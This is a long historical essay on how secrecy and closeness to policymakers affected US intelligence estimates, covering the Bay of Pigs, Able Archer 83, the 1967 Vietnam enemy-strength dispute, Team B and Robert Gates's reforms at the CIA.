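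Bissell borrowed a few of Amory's technical experts, whom he chose and briefed himself and swore to silence, but they told Amory roughly what was going on. On the Saturday before the landing, Amory, who was to be duty officer the next day, told Dulles that he knew and asked what he should do if anything came up. Dulles answered abruptly that Amory had nothing to do with it. Amory came in on Sunday, opened the cables from Uruguay and Nigeria, and went home to play five sets of tennis.

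The secret was also leaking outside the agency. Four months before the landing, Cuban agents filed a detailed report on the exiles' training base in Guatemala, which the National Security Archive (2026) has published. American newspapers covered the recruiting and training for more than three months, according to *Survey Report by CIA Inspector General Kirkpatrick, October 1961* (Kirkpatrick, 1961). An analyst who read the papers could have guessed that an operation was coming, but not its date, location or assumptions. By then the security rules did little to keep the plan from Castro, but they still limited whom the planners consulted.

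Kirkpatrick's report is the fullest source on the planners' use of intelligence, though it needs to be read with care. His team interviewed about 125 CIA employees while memories were fresh, but he was rumoured to want Bissell's job. *Bay of Pigs Volume V* (2016), part of the agency's official history, calls his later publications on the affair "obviously self-serving". Bissell's assistant, Tracy Barnes, wrote a long rebuttal of the report. In *The CIA's Internal Probe of the Bay of Pigs Affair*, Warner (1998) finds weaknesses in both the report and the rebuttal, but thinks the disaster was too large for Barnes to shift the blame away from the agency.

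### What the planners assumed and what the estimators wrote

In March 1960 President Eisenhower approved a plan to infiltrate trained Cubans, who would build up guerrilla groups over many months. Supply drops failed and Castro's security service arrested agents. By November the planners had switched to landing a conventional force. They still needed a resistance inside Cuba, and they hoped the shock of the landing would set off an uprising.

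The planning papers became more hopeful as the invasion approached. The paper of 11 March 1961 counted about 1,200 guerrillas and 1,000 other active opponents of the regime. A month later the figure was "nearly 7,000 insurgents", with no number for guerrillas. Kirkpatrick thought "insurgents" had come to include potential rebels and ordinary civilians who disliked Castro. The planners held arms for 30,000 Cubans, who were to slip unarmed through Castro's army and wade through swamps to reach the beach. Kirkpatrick concluded that the agency had "no intelligence evidence" that significant numbers could or would do so.

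Sherman Kent's estimators were more pessimistic. On 27 January 1961 Kent sent Dulles a secret memorandum, "Is Time on Our Side in Cuba?" Kent's board did not know of the invasion plans, according to a National Security Archive chronology quoted by the A-Mark Foundation. The memorandum argued against the view that Cubans were eager to rise up. It predicted that Castro would probably go on losing popular support, but that his control over daily life and his improving security forces would more than make up for the loss. The intelligence agencies' jointly agreed reports put his army at 32,000 men and his militia at 200,000.

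The secrecy had exceptions. Around the beginning of February the planners wanted a senior review inside the agency, so they briefed one member of Kent's office, Admiral Wright, along with two generals. The State Department's *February 1961* lists a memorandum that Abbot Smith, another of Kent's colleagues, sent to Dulles that month on how other countries would probably react to certain American moves against Castro. The estimators could evidently assess the consequences of American action when asked.

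The planners relied on their own intelligence section to judge whether there would be an uprising. They set it up in September 1960, with four officers and several secretaries, under the Marine colonel who was preparing the landing. Its chief both received reports from across the government and interpreted them. Kirkpatrick judged that officers so deeply engaged in the invasion could not be fully objective, and that this had strongly influenced the conclusion that a landing would trigger a revolt. He thought a senior specialist with no stake in the operation should have made that judgment.

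Need-to-know rules also meant that few people could check the unit's work. The chief of the project's regular intelligence section had no clearance for aerial photographs, could not enter the war room and was not invited to staff meetings. In the final weeks, his staff could not read incoming cables from agents run by the colonel's officers. Nobody at the project's large base in Miami had clearance for photographs, and case officers there had to interpret individual reports themselves. Critics later made a related complaint about the small cleared group that drafted the assessment of Russian interference in the 2016 election.

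Of the two groups judging Cuban opinion, the one that knew about the landing expected an uprising, and most people in the other doubted there would be one. No uprising came. After the first air strikes on 15 April, Castro's police arrested tens of thousands of suspects, the kind of control Kent's board had described. Later that year Kent told Dulles, in *Memorandum From the Chairman of the Board of National Estimates*, that the regime could cope with any internal threat in the foreseeable future, though by then that was an easier judgment.

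The two groups differed in more than what they knew, so this comparison is weaker evidence for keeping advisers uninformed than it seems. The colonel's officers were assessing their own commander's plan while working day and night to carry it out, whereas Kent's analysts answered to nobody who was running the operation. Kent's analysts also almost certainly knew what answer Washington would have liked. The National Security Archive's *The Bay of Pigs Invasion/Playa Girón* records that Kennedy had called during his election campaign for support to Castro's opponents in exile and in Cuba. The analysts still wrote an unwelcome paper, so the case probably supports Kent's argument for institutional separation more than it supports hiding operations from analysts.

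### How the estimate reached Kennedy

The analysts' view did reach the president, but through Bissell. Amory recalled an estimate from Kent's office, agreed to by the State and Defense Departments, that Castro's hold on Cuba was growing stronger. By his account, Bissell repeatedly used it to argue to Kennedy that it was now or never. Amory was speaking five years later and had his own directorate to defend, but a paper the CIA gave Kennedy on 17 February 1961 contains the same argument, that after about six months only a sizeable regular force would be able to overthrow Castro.

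The estimate also gave a reason not to land. If Castro's police were tightening their control, an uprising was already unlikely and becoming more so. Anyone who had written the estimate and heard Bissell's argument could easily have pointed this out. Kent's analysts did not know what Bissell was using their work to recommend, so they could not object. In Curlee's terms, this was selective use, which analysts can protest only if they know what the policymaker is deciding.

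Kent's office did not know about the plan, so no one pressed it to find more guerrillas, and its view of Castro's strength stayed independent. But the estimators had addressed whether time favoured Castro, while the plan depended on what Cubans would do in the week after a landing. The economists' example of an adviser who cannot tell which fact the decision depends on only partly fits this case, because the January memorandum did discuss the prospects of an uprising. The main loss was that nobody consulted the people who had the answer.

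### How far secrecy explains the decision

Secrecy explains why no disinterested analyst examined the assumption about an uprising, but it explains less of the decision to go ahead, because people who knew about the plan had similar doubts and did not stop it. In June 1960 the CIA told the National Security Council that no strong dissident groups had yet emerged. In December Colonel Edward Lansdale, an expert on guerrilla warfare, questioned Dulles about whether Cubans would rise. Before the landing, officials of the new administration discussed the chances of an uprising but could not agree on what to recommend, according to another entry that the A-Mark Foundation reproduces. The CIA's chief of operations for the clandestine services received at least two warnings that the project was perilously mismanaged and declined to get involved.

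Kirkpatrick thought the existing intelligence studies were a clear warning that the plan needed a calm reappraisal. He blamed haste and overwork for the failure to make one. The exiles were restive, Guatemala wanted them gone, and the rainy season was coming.

Warner also describes a misunderstanding between the CIA and the White House that more analysis might not have resolved. He cites the historian Piero Gleijeses, who argued that the CIA's leaders tacitly expected Kennedy to send American troops if the exiles were about to lose. The White House believed that the exiles could slip away and fight on as guerrillas. Planners who were counting on American troops would have had little reason to worry about whether Cubans would rise up, so a sceptical paper from Kent would probably not have changed their minds.

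Barnes argued that nobody had tested the theory of an uprising, because Kennedy cancelled the air strikes planned for the morning of the landing, which were meant to destroy the rest of Castro's aircraft. Kirkpatrick pointed to the mass arrests, which the strikes two days earlier had set off and which more bombing would not have undone. Kirkpatrick is more convincing on the uprising. Kent's estimators had no special authority on the military question of whether the exiles could have held the beach for longer.

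Dulles's successor, John McCone, began consulting the analysts about operations, though he burned most of the twenty copies of Kirkpatrick's report to keep it from the agency's critics. According to Amory, the CIA undertook no political overthrow or major guerrilla raid under McCone without asking Amory's directorate for comments. The analysts would ask how many people the planners really had in the country, then say whether the government would fall if all of them rose at once. Because the analysts knew the operation's purpose, they faced some pressure when judging its premise, but they had a chance to object.

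### Able Archer 83 and the estimates of 1984

McCone's practice covered the CIA's own operations. American analysts could still be poorly informed about what their own country's armed forces were doing, and in 1984 this affected a judgment about whether Soviet leaders feared a nuclear attack.

Able Archer was a regular NATO exercise in which headquarters staffs practised the procedures for ordering the use of nuclear weapons. The November 1983 exercise simulated successive stages of alert and then a nuclear release. Tensions were already high because a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner in September and the United States was about to deploy new missiles in West Germany. Since 1981 Soviet intelligence officers had been looking for signs of a surprise nuclear attack, in a programme known as RYAN. During the exercise, Soviet commanders put air units in East Germany and Poland on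 heightened readiness. Lieutenant General Leonard Perroots, the intelligence chief of the US Air Force in Europe, advised against raising the American alert in response.

Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was spying for Britain, reported that Moscow's fear was real. American analysts examined the question in a special estimate in May 1984 and again in August. They strongly believed that Soviet leaders saw no genuine danger of imminent war. They attributed the alarming talk largely to propaganda, aimed partly at Western opinion on the new missiles, and found ordinary explanations for most of the military activity.

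Perroots was uneasy about the episode, and a letter he wrote in 1989 led the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a panel of outside advisers, to review it. In *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), which the government declassified in 2015, the Board concluded that the agencies had given too little weight to the possibility that Soviet fear was real. The president had therefore received assessments that understated the risk. The Board thought the United States might unintentionally have put its relations with the Soviet Union "on a hair trigger". It said Perroots and his fellow officers had made the right decision, but by instinct, because no one had told them how Soviet thinking might be changing.

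Analysts working on the 1984 estimates knew about Able Archer. They probably knew much less about the American probes that began in 1981, when bombers flew towards Soviet airspace and warships exercised near Soviet coasts. In April 1983, during a large exercise in the Pacific, US Navy aircraft flew over a Soviet-held island in the Kurils. Fred Iklé, a senior Pentagon official at the time, later recalled that officials wrote nothing down about the probes. According to the Board, nobody had compared Soviet and American moves in detail by the time the May estimate appeared.

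That gap could easily distort a judgment. An analyst who does not know about an American flight over the Kurils may take a Soviet complaint about provocation for propaganda, and a Soviet alert that follows a probe may look like routine training. Willmoore Kendall had objected in 1949 to this kind of unstated guess about American policy, and in 1984 the guess was that American forces had done little to frighten the Soviets.

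The Board's main objection was instead to the drafters' confidence. They had little intelligence on what Soviet leaders were thinking, yet offered one firm conclusion where the Board wanted alternative explanations and a comparison of the risks in each. An analyst with full knowledge of American operations could have made the same mistake.

Several historians doubt that there was much of a scare. Vojtech Mastny, in *How Able Was "Able Archer"?* (2009), pointed out that the Soviet bloc had good sources inside NATO, among them Rainer Rupp, an East German agent at its headquarters, who saw no preparations for war. Simon Miles, in *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020), used archives from former Soviet bloc countries to argue that their intelligence services recognised Able Archer as an exercise and that RYAN was far from a working system in 1983. Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, a former senior officer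 of the Soviet general staff, later said he did not remember the exercise. The Board had relied heavily on Gordievsky and on the unusual military moves. Many of the highest Soviet records remain closed, so the doubters' case is strong but not conclusive.

If Miles is right, the 1984 estimates were correct on the central question despite the secrecy. Secrecy would still have made them less reliable, because the drafters could not have known whether the information withheld about American operations would change their answer. If the Board is right, secrecy contributed to the error but mattered less than the shortage of sources in Moscow and the decision to give a single explanation.

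Not knowing about the probes also did little to shield the drafters from their government's preferences, because anyone in Washington could see that a finding of genuine Soviet fear of attack would embarrass an administration that had built its policy on military pressure. Those preferences were not uniform, however. A week after the exercise, Reagan wrote in his diary that Soviet leaders were "so paranoid about being attacked" that someone ought to reassure them. The Board criticised the drafters' method but did not accuse them of slanting their analysis.

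In both cases, officials could have given analysts what they lacked without saying what answer they hoped for. Kent's office was not asked in 1961 how Cubans would respond to a landing, and Dulles could have asked Kent about a landing by a few hundred, a few thousand or no exiles at all. The 1984 drafters were asked the relevant question but lacked half of the evidence, and the Pentagon could have given them a log of American flights and ship movements near the Soviet Union. Security was a reason to limit how many people saw such information, but a handful of cleared analysts outside the operation would have been enough.

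## Counting enemy forces in Vietnam, 1967

In 1967, CIA analysts working on Vietnam knew they had to estimate how many enemy forces the United States faced in South Vietnam. Over that summer they also learned which answer the American military command in Saigon wanted. The CIA analysts who assessed Cuba in 1961 had not known what decision their work would serve.

General William Westmoreland's command kept the official count of enemy units and their strength, called the order of battle. The war had few front lines, so officials judged progress largely by whether enemy forces were shrinking. In mid-1967 Westmoreland's staff predicted that the enemy would soon reach a "crossover," after which it would lose people faster than it could replace them. The officers who estimated enemy strength therefore worked for the general whose success was judged by their estimates.

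Harold Ford's *CIA and the Vietnam Policymakers*, completed in 1997, is the CIA's own history of the dispute. Ford had drafted estimates on Vietnam and had friends on both sides of the argument, but he mostly sides with the CIA's working analysts.

### Who counted as an enemy

Few people disputed the number of regular soldiers, who belonged either to the North Vietnamese army or to the Viet Cong, the communist-led insurgents in the South. In a May 1967 paper, the CIA (1967) thought the official figure of 115,000 was probably fairly accurate. The dispute was about the service troops who moved supplies, the village guerrillas, the political officials and, above all, the militia. Militia members were villagers of all ages, many of them women and most unarmed, who kept order, built bunkers and warned of approaching troops.

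Leaving the militia out made the count of enemy forces misleading, because the command still subtracted militia deaths from it. If 100 people die and 30 of them belonged to groups missing from the count, subtracting all 100 makes the enemy look weaker than it is.

The command had counted the militia for years. When Samuel Adams, the CIA analyst who started the dispute, began working on Vietnam in August 1965, the official list already included a combined 112,760 guerrillas and self-defence forces, as Adams (1984) recalled in *Oral History Transcript*. George Allen, a CIA officer who had helped produce the original number in Saigon in early 1962, called it a "guesstimate" that nobody had researched since.

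### What the captured documents showed

From late 1965 American troops captured many enemy documents, including Viet Cong personnel records. Adams worked through them at CIA headquarters. He described the results in the CIA's *Comments on the Current Drafts of the Introductory Note and Text* (1967), a memorandum he wrote for the record after losing the argument. In September 1966 he suggested that the official figure for irregulars, meaning guerrillas and militia, should at least double. A longer study at the end of the year, with 83 footnotes that mostly cited captured documents, put the number of irregulars at 250,000 to 300,000. Soon afterwards a newly translated document gave the Viet Cong's own figure for early 1966 as 330,000. By December 1966 Adams believed the enemy's total strength was about 600,000.

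His superiors were slow to use this work. They did not publish the longer study, saying that the command was about to publish its own, but a year later the command still had not done so. The Vietnam War Commemoration's *Week of December 21* describes another report, labeled "Indefinite Hold", that turned up in a headquarters safe.

Ford shows that Adams had allies, although Adams later presented himself as a lone dissenter. George Carver, who handled Vietnam for the CIA's director, Richard Helms, advised in January 1967 that the official total should perhaps double. Sherman Kent's old office did not accept Adams's highest totals, but it agreed that there were probably 250,000 to 300,000 irregulars. In May the CIA told the State Department that the enemy's total strength was probably around 500,000. Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense, had by then lost faith in the command's reporting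 and asked the CIA for regular assessments of its own.

Adams drew his main findings from documents in 1966, before Saigon made its ceiling an issue. He did know the official number. He may also have trusted the Viet Cong's records too much, since local officials had reasons to exaggerate their strength. He thought some probably did, but not by much.

### The ceiling of 300,000

At a conference in Honolulu in February 1967, the command and the CIA seemed close to agreement. In *Intelligence Drama*, Blood attributes the renewed dispute to a change of leadership in the command's intelligence staff. In July, Colonel Gaines Hawkins, who ran the staff's order-of-battle section, told Allen that he had to keep the total within 300,000. "I personally share your 500,000 estimate," he said, "but we cannot accept it."

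The command had some technical reasons for its lower figures, since it relied heavily on South Vietnamese sources and generally did not use intercepted radio signals. But its cables also openly discussed public reaction. On 20 August Westmoreland's deputy, General Creighton Abrams, warned the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff that counting the militia would give a total of 420,000 to 431,000, while the press in Saigon had been given a figure of about 299,000. He wrote that the command had been "projecting an image of success" and that reporters would draw "an erroneous and gloomy conclusion as to the meaning of the increase". He wanted the militia left out of the count altogether.

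Abrams was right that a higher total would have reflected better counting rather than growth in enemy forces. The command could have explained this to reporters, but only by admitting that its earlier figures were wrong.

Robert Komer, who ran the pacification programme under Westmoreland, had been making the same case to Carver since June. He cabled that raising the estimate of enemy forces would make it look as if the Americans had not been wearing them down. CIA officers in Saigon, who worked alongside the command, had tended to defend the command's ceiling on the estimate for fear of embarrassment.

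### The bargain in Saigon

Helms wanted one agreed estimate. After the analysts deadlocked in Washington, he sent Carver to Saigon in September with a team that included Adams. On 10 September Carver cabled that the command was "stonewalling, obviously under orders", and that Westmoreland had apparently given instructions "tantamount to direct order" that the total must not pass 300,000. The next day the command's intelligence chief called its figures a final offer. Komer objected that any number for the militia would produce "a politically unacceptable total over 400,000". According to Allen, Komer told Carver at dinner that the true figure was "beside the point".

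Three days later Carver accepted most of the command's position, over Adams's protests. The agencies would publish no number for the militia.

The table is based on the CIA's *Background Statement on Samuel A. Adams* (1975), prepared after Adams had gone public, and *The 'Order of Battle' Problem* (1968), a CIA memorandum by Carver. Figures are rounded to the nearest thousand.

| | Command's previous count | Washington draft, August 1967 | Command's position, September 1967 | Estimate, November 1967 |
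|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular soldiers | 117,000 | 121,000 | 119,000 | 118,000 |
| Service troops | 26,000 | 40,000–60,000 | 29,000 | 35,000–40,000 |
| Guerrillas | 113,000, with militia | 60,000–100,000 | 65,000 | 70,000–90,000 |
| Militia | Counted with guerrillas | 120,000 | No figure | No figure |
| Political officials | 39,000 | 90,000 | 85,000 | 75,000–85,000 |
| Total | 294,000 | 431,000–491,000 | 298,000 | 298,000–333,000 |

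The command had accepted some of the new evidence. It more than doubled its figure for political officials, which added about 46,000 people. But it also dropped the militia and recounted the guerrillas, which removed about 48,000. Its total rose by only 4,000 and stayed just under the ceiling.

Whether Helms ordered the concession is still uncertain. Adams and Komer both said that he did, and Adams remembered a cable that left the team no choice. In a 1975 statement, the CIA denied that any such cable existed, and Ford found none in the files. Helms told Ford in 1992 that he did not remember sending one. He would not have needed to send an order if, as he also told Ford, Carver already knew his view that the agencies had to agree and that "it didn't mean a damn what particular figures were agreed to".

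### The estimate of November 1967

Two more months of drafting followed. Adams traced how the figure for service troops shrank over successive drafts from 75,000–100,000 to 50,000–75,000, then 40,000–60,000, and finally "at least" 35,000–40,000. A phrase allowing that the number might be considerably higher also disappeared. He called the history of the text "one of attacks by soldiers and politicians, and retreats by intelligence officials".

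Adams's best argument concerned the number of guerrillas. Captured documents put it at 170,000 or more in early 1966, and the estimate was now 70,000 to 90,000, a fall of at least 47 per cent. But according to South Vietnamese government figures, the population under Viet Cong control had fallen by only 31 per cent over roughly the same period. Either the documents' figure was too high or the estimate was too low, and Adams thought any exaggeration in the documents was probably small.

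The agencies issued *Special National Intelligence Estimate, SNIE 14.3-67* on 13 November. They left the political officials out of the military total because the officials' functions were not mainly military, and the militia because such groups "are not offensive military forces" (CIA, 1967). In the next sentence, they conceded that some militia members were among the enemy's military losses. They also wrote that the enemy's whole organisation was considerably larger than its military force, and that the militia might have numbered 150,000 in early 1966.

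Busy officials read the conclusions first, and the figures there covered only regulars and guerrillas, at most 208,000 in total. The previous year's estimate had given 285,000 to 305,000. To a reader comparing the two, the enemy would seem to have lost close to 100,000 people, although much of the difference came from the change in categories. The new estimate also stressed that enemy strength was declining. A week later Westmoreland told the National Press Club in Washington that the enemy was certainly losing and saw his own forces "steadily declining".

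### The Tet offensive

On 30 January 1968, during Tet, the Vietnamese new year, communist forces attacked Saigon and 39 of South Vietnam's 44 provincial capitals. Within three weeks the CIA had concluded that various kinds of irregulars had taken part. The command's own figures were no longer consistent. It reported 38,600 enemy dead in the offensive and its aftermath, from an attacking force it estimated at 77,000. At the usual ratio of three wounded for every two killed, total casualties would have been 96,500, more than the whole force.

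In March Carver wrote to Helms that the enemy's strength before Tet had been 515,000 to 600,000. He called the published figures a compromise and attributed part of the problem to the command's wish to "maximize the appearance of operational progress".

Tet supported the CIA analysts' view that the irregulars were militarily important, but it did not confirm any particular count of enemy forces. Carver later argued that the enemy's failure to follow up the attacks showed that the Saigon figures had been about right. A more accurate count might not have produced a warning. In December, the CIA's Saigon station forecast a nationwide offensive, but analysts at headquarters, most of whom believed the higher numbers, dismissed the forecast. The agencies' review after Tet found, though, that estimates of enemy losses and recruitment had "degraded our image of the enemy".

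### The case for the command

The CIA's 1975 statement defends the bargain by distinguishing an order of battle from an estimate. Analysts add a unit to an order of battle only on strict evidence, such as prisoners or several captured documents, so the count is always cautious and out of date. An estimate uses judgment to fill the gaps and comes out higher. The statement also calls it reasonable to leave the militia out of a count of combat forces. R. Jack Smith, who ran CIA analysis in 1967, thought it would have been dishonest to insist on higher figures that rested on "spongy" evidence.

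These are serious arguments, and some analysts on both sides probably believed them. But they do not explain why the command counted the militia while its number was small and dropped it when the number grew. In September 1967 the command's intelligence staff had produced a draft study that put the militia at 120,000, the same figure as the Washington draft, so it had an estimate it could have published. Colonel Daniel Graham, who defended the 300,000 ceiling against Carver, later admitted to Allen that he had never believed that figure.

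In 1982 a CBS documentary, on which Adams was a consultant, accused Westmoreland's command of conspiring to hide the enemy's true strength. Westmoreland sued for libel. At the trial, Hawkins and Westmoreland's former intelligence chief, General Joseph McChristian, testified that the ceiling had been artificial and political. Westmoreland dropped the suit in February 1985, before the jury reached a verdict, and CBS said it had not meant to call him unpatriotic or disloyal. The historian Edwin Moïse notes that the trial made public a huge amount of information about the dispute.

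The charge that the command deceived the president is weaker than the charge that it misled the public. A week after the estimate appeared, national security adviser Walt Rostow warned Johnson that reporters might seize on the "previous underestimate", which suggests both men knew earlier figures had been too low.

### Separate agencies and a single text

The command's analysts were under orders not to exceed a ceiling, so hiding Westmoreland's preference from them would have achieved nothing. Institutional separation did make a difference among the CIA's working analysts, whose promotion did not depend on Westmoreland. They produced the higher figures and kept to them. Carver even let Adams circulate his memorandum against the estimate inside the agency.

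The separation was weaker higher up. Helms answered to a president who needed to show progress, and was already fighting the military and the White House over whether the bombing of North Vietnam was working. Ford thinks Helms gave way on the count partly to save his strength for that argument. Helms also had to bargain for the military's signature, which made it almost impossible to keep the CIA from learning the preferred answer, because the military had to state its position to defend it. An agency that mainly wants agreement will also tend to give way to one that cares only about the number.

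An official who read the November estimate saw the CIA and the military apparently agreeing, when the CIA had dropped its own figure to match the military's. That reader could become overconfident, like the boss in the yes-men model who mistakes a repetition of his own view for a second opinion. Helms could have published the disagreement, as Kent's procedure allowed, but he preferred not to send the president a divided estimate.

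In April 1968 the agencies tried again to agree on a count and failed. In May Helms reported both positions to the White House. The command and the Defense Department's intelligence agency put the enemy at 280,000 to 330,000, and the CIA at 450,000 to 600,000.

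## Estimates of the Soviet Union, 1976 to 1991: outside critics and closer ties to policy

During the Vietnam dispute, the CIA and the military signed a single text that left out most of their disagreement. In 1976 the CIA's director instead let a panel of outsiders write a rival paper on Soviet nuclear strategy. In 1982 Robert Gates, the new head of CIA analysis, began moving his analysts closer to the officials who read their work. Both steps reduced the distance that Kent had come to defend, and critics said both let officials' preferences into the analysis.

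### An outside panel with a known opinion

Every year the agencies wrote a National Intelligence Estimate on Soviet forces for a nuclear war with the United States. The Soviet arsenal had grown steadily for a decade, and some officials thought the estimates kept understating it. Warner reports that in 1969 President Nixon complained that projections of Soviet weapons had been well below the actual numbers for four years.

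The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, the outside body that later reviewed the 1983 war scare, agreed. In August 1975 its chairman proposed to President Ford that a second group analyse the evidence in competition with the agencies. William Colby, the director of central intelligence, asked the Board to examine an existing estimate first. The Board found weaknesses in the estimate and repeated its proposal in April 1976. Colby's successor, George Bush, accepted it. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence reconstructed these events in *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode* (1978), without judging who had been right about the Soviet Union.

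The outsiders formed three panels, which became known as Team B. According to Militarist Monitor's *Remembering Team B*, one studied the accuracy of Soviet missiles, another studied the threat that Soviet air defences posed to American bombers, and the third studied Soviet objectives. Members of the Board helped choose the panelists. Richard Pipes, a Harvard historian of Russia, led the panel on objectives. The CIA's *First Meeting of Team B on Soviet Strategic Policies and Objectives* (1976) lists among those present Paul Wolfowitz, later deputy secretary of defense, and General Daniel Graham. As a colonel, Graham had defended the ceiling of 300,000 on enemy forces in Vietnam.

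Team B's *Soviet Strategic Objectives* (1976) describes the panel's task as examining the evidence independently and determining "whether a good case could be made" that Soviet aims were more ambitious than the estimates held. The members therefore knew what their sponsors suspected before they read the files, and the sponsors had picked people who were likely to agree. The Senate committee concluded that the panel's make-up had "predetermined" the outcome.

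Two senators on the committee disagreed. Daniel Patrick Moynihan argued that the Board wanted to know why earlier estimates had misled their readers, so it was reasonable to choose people who had doubted those estimates. He wrote that a similar exercise in 1962 might have recruited analysts who had doubted the "missile gap", the supposed Soviet lead that had alarmed Washington a few years earlier. Malcolm Wallop thought the word "predetermined" came close to accusing scholars of dishonesty.

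Moynihan's defence is fair but incomplete. An advocate can find the best case for a neglected view, and readers who know they are hearing an advocate can allow for that. But they also need an equally able advocate on the other side. The agencies' own drafters held a wide range of opinions and had no opposing thesis to defend. The agencies also sent fairly junior specialists to debate Team B's well-known and articulate members.

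### What Team B claimed, and what later evidence showed

Team B argued that the Soviet Union meant to surpass the United States in strategic arms and was already doing so. It thought the estimates had missed this because they measured Soviet forces by an American doctrine, mutual assured destruction. Under that doctrine, each side is safe as long as it can still devastate the other after being attacked. But Soviet military writers treated nuclear war as winnable.

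Wallop listed the errors behind this argument. As the Soviet buildup began, estimators judged that Moscow would not try to match the number of American missiles. When it came close, they said it was unlikely to go much higher, and when it did, they said it would not seek decisive superiority.

When evidence about particular weapons was thin, the panel tended to assume the worst. It projected that the Soviet Union would have about 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, when it actually had fewer than half that number. The panel found no sign that the Soviet navy had a way of tracking submarines without sound, but suggested that the navy might have one in service.

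Later evidence partly supported both sides. The buildup was real, and Gates said in 1991 that the CIA's assessments of Soviet strategic forces had, if anything, occasionally been too low. He also thought the CIA had overstated the size of the Soviet economy and so understated the share that went to the military. But in 1983 the CIA reported that Soviet weapons procurement had stopped growing. Another estimate from the Reagan years found Soviet missiles less accurate than analysts had believed. According to The Nation's *The Evil Abstraction*, Lawrence Gershwin, who oversaw estimates of strategic weapons, said this finding "caused a lot of grief".

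Judgments about Soviet intentions are harder to check. Soviet officers planned to win a war if one came, as officers usually do, but that does not show that their leaders were preparing to start one. The former diplomat Raymond Garthoff, quoted in Powerbase's *Team B*, was not surprised that a panel with ominous assumptions reached "more ominous findings".

The exercise did correct some complacency. The committee found that the two technical panels had made a clearly constructive contribution, with real give and take between the two sides. There was much less exchange on Soviet objectives, and that panel spent much of its effort criticising old estimates, although its sponsors had agreed that it would write alternatives to parts of the new one. According to a later CIA memorandum, the exercise nevertheless created interest in deeper analysis of Soviet objectives, which had previously been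 in little demand.

Team B's effect on that year's official estimate was modest. *Declassified National Intelligence Estimates on the Soviet Union and International Communism* dates Team B's report to 1 December 1976 and the estimate to 21 December. A newspaper article said that Team B had turned the estimate around "180 degrees", which the committee called incorrect. The estimate did mention that Soviet planners thought in terms of winning, but Wallop complained that it still measured both sides' forces by the American doctrine. Senator Gary Hart thought the exercise had intimidated analysts who held more balanced views, but there is little sign of this in the 1976 text.

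The panel had more influence on public argument, partly because someone leaked its conclusions. Moynihan wrote that by 1978 its view of Soviet aims had gone "from heresy to respectability". In *Team B*, Pipes later cited the exercise as one reason American strategists had turned away from mutual assured destruction.

### Gates's case for closeness

Gates had started as a CIA analyst and then worked on the National Security Council staff and in the White House under three presidents. William Casey, President Reagan's director of central intelligence, put him in charge of analysis in January 1982. Three days later Gates gave his analysts a speech, published in the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Nomination of Robert M. Gates* (1992). He told them that much of their work reached policymakers too late or was irrelevant to policymakers' problems, and he compared his managers to car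 designers, few of whom had ever driven a car. He said that some analysts could not read the language of the country they covered, and that others cited objectivity and independence to avoid the questions that mattered most to the government.

He later summed up his doctrine by saying that analysts had to be "down in the trenches with the policymakers". He argued that they could not provide relevant or timely analysis unless they understood the issues, American objectives, how decisions were made and the people who made them. By Davis's account, he wanted every assessment to spell out its implications for American policy and, ideally, to point to an opportunity or a threat.

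Gates's reforms brought analysts closer to policymakers and tightened control inside the CIA. Anyone who ran an analytic division, or hoped to, would spend at least a year in a policy agency or another office that used CIA analysis. Each analyst would have a file of past work, and promotion would depend mainly on that file. A new evaluation staff, which he called his "junkyard dog", would review what the directorate published. Until further notice, he would also read every draft assessment before it went out. He invited analysts with serious objections to write to him directly and promised that nobody would suffer for doing so.

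Many analysts preferred their usual way of working and cited Kent in its defence, but closer contact brought improvements. Davis describes a sharp rise in short papers answering particular officials' questions, and similar growth in briefings and informal conversations. New centres for counterterrorism and counternarcotics put analysts beside the officers who collected intelligence. One senior policy official rated analysts' support in 1989 and 1990 highly, though he had worked hard at the relationship himself. Current reports also began to separate facts from comment, so readers could more easily see how much an analyst had inferred. That change came from Gates's editing rules, so an agency could adopt it without moving its analysts closer to policymakers.

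### The paper on the attempt to kill the Pope

In 1991 George Bush, by then president, nominated Gates to be director of central intelligence. At the hearings, former colleagues accused Gates of slanting analysis to suit Casey. The most prominent, Melvin Goodman, had run a division of the CIA's Office of Soviet Analysis. According to In These Times' *Gates Confirmation Hearings Will Recall His Past Intelligence Distortions*, Goodman accused Gates of imposing judgments over analysts' protests and suppressing work that did not support Casey's agenda.

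One of the disputed papers concerned the 1981 shooting of Pope John Paul II by Mehmet Ali Agca, a Turkish gunman. An Italian judge investigated a possible link to Bulgaria, whose intelligence service worked closely with the Soviet Union's. Casey believed Moscow was involved. In early 1985, after new reports from a sensitive source, Gates asked for a paper on the question.

By his own testimony, Gates told Lance Haus, the manager in charge, that Casey was convinced of Soviet involvement, but that Gates himself was agnostic and expected Haus to be too. The instruction was proper, but in giving it Gates also repeated the answer Casey preferred. Haus said that everyone involved already knew Casey's view, and that he himself did not care about it.

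Elizabeth Seeger, who had followed the case for about three years, wrote about the shooting. Kay Oliver, from the Soviet office, covered Moscow's possible motives and its record of assassinations. At the planning meeting, Oliver suggested that examining other explanations might give a fuller assessment. The managers kept the focus on Soviet involvement, which they considered the question that mattered to American policy. The finished paper was titled *Agca's Attempt to Kill the Pope: The Case for Soviet Involvement*.

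In a draft preface to her section, Oliver wrote that the paper made the case that Soviet complicity was plausible but did not fully develop the argument against it. Haus cut the preface because he found it "wishy washy and redundant". The paper then went to the president, the vice president, and the secretaries of state and defense.

John Hibbits, a branch chief in the Soviet office, wrote a critique of the paper at the request of Douglas MacEachin, who ran the office. He saw the paper as an effort by Casey, "using Gates", to go further than the evidence allowed. He feared that busy readers would read only its main judgments and conclude that the CIA blamed Moscow. He thought the paper had not yet gone out when he wrote his memorandum, dated 20 May, but the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's list of declassified documents includes one from 23 April about delivering numbered copies.

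The people who produced the paper defended Gates under oath. Haus said that he had drafted the main judgments himself and that Gates had made only minor edits. Seeger, who had since left the CIA, recalled that Gates had rejected a new title that would have tied the shooting more closely to the Kremlin. Gates testified that he had asked for a section on gaps and inconsistencies in the evidence, and that others remembered this too. Given this testimony, and because Goodman took no part in writing the paper, his claim that Gates personally rewrote its conclusions is weak.

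Oliver also disputed Goodman's claim that good sources had cleared the Soviet Union, because a KGB officer who had heard nothing about a plot might have been outside the small circle that knew. Her point is sound, but it means very little evidence could count against Soviet involvement. Casey applied a similar standard to Soviet support for terrorism, telling analysts that "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence", according to Davis.

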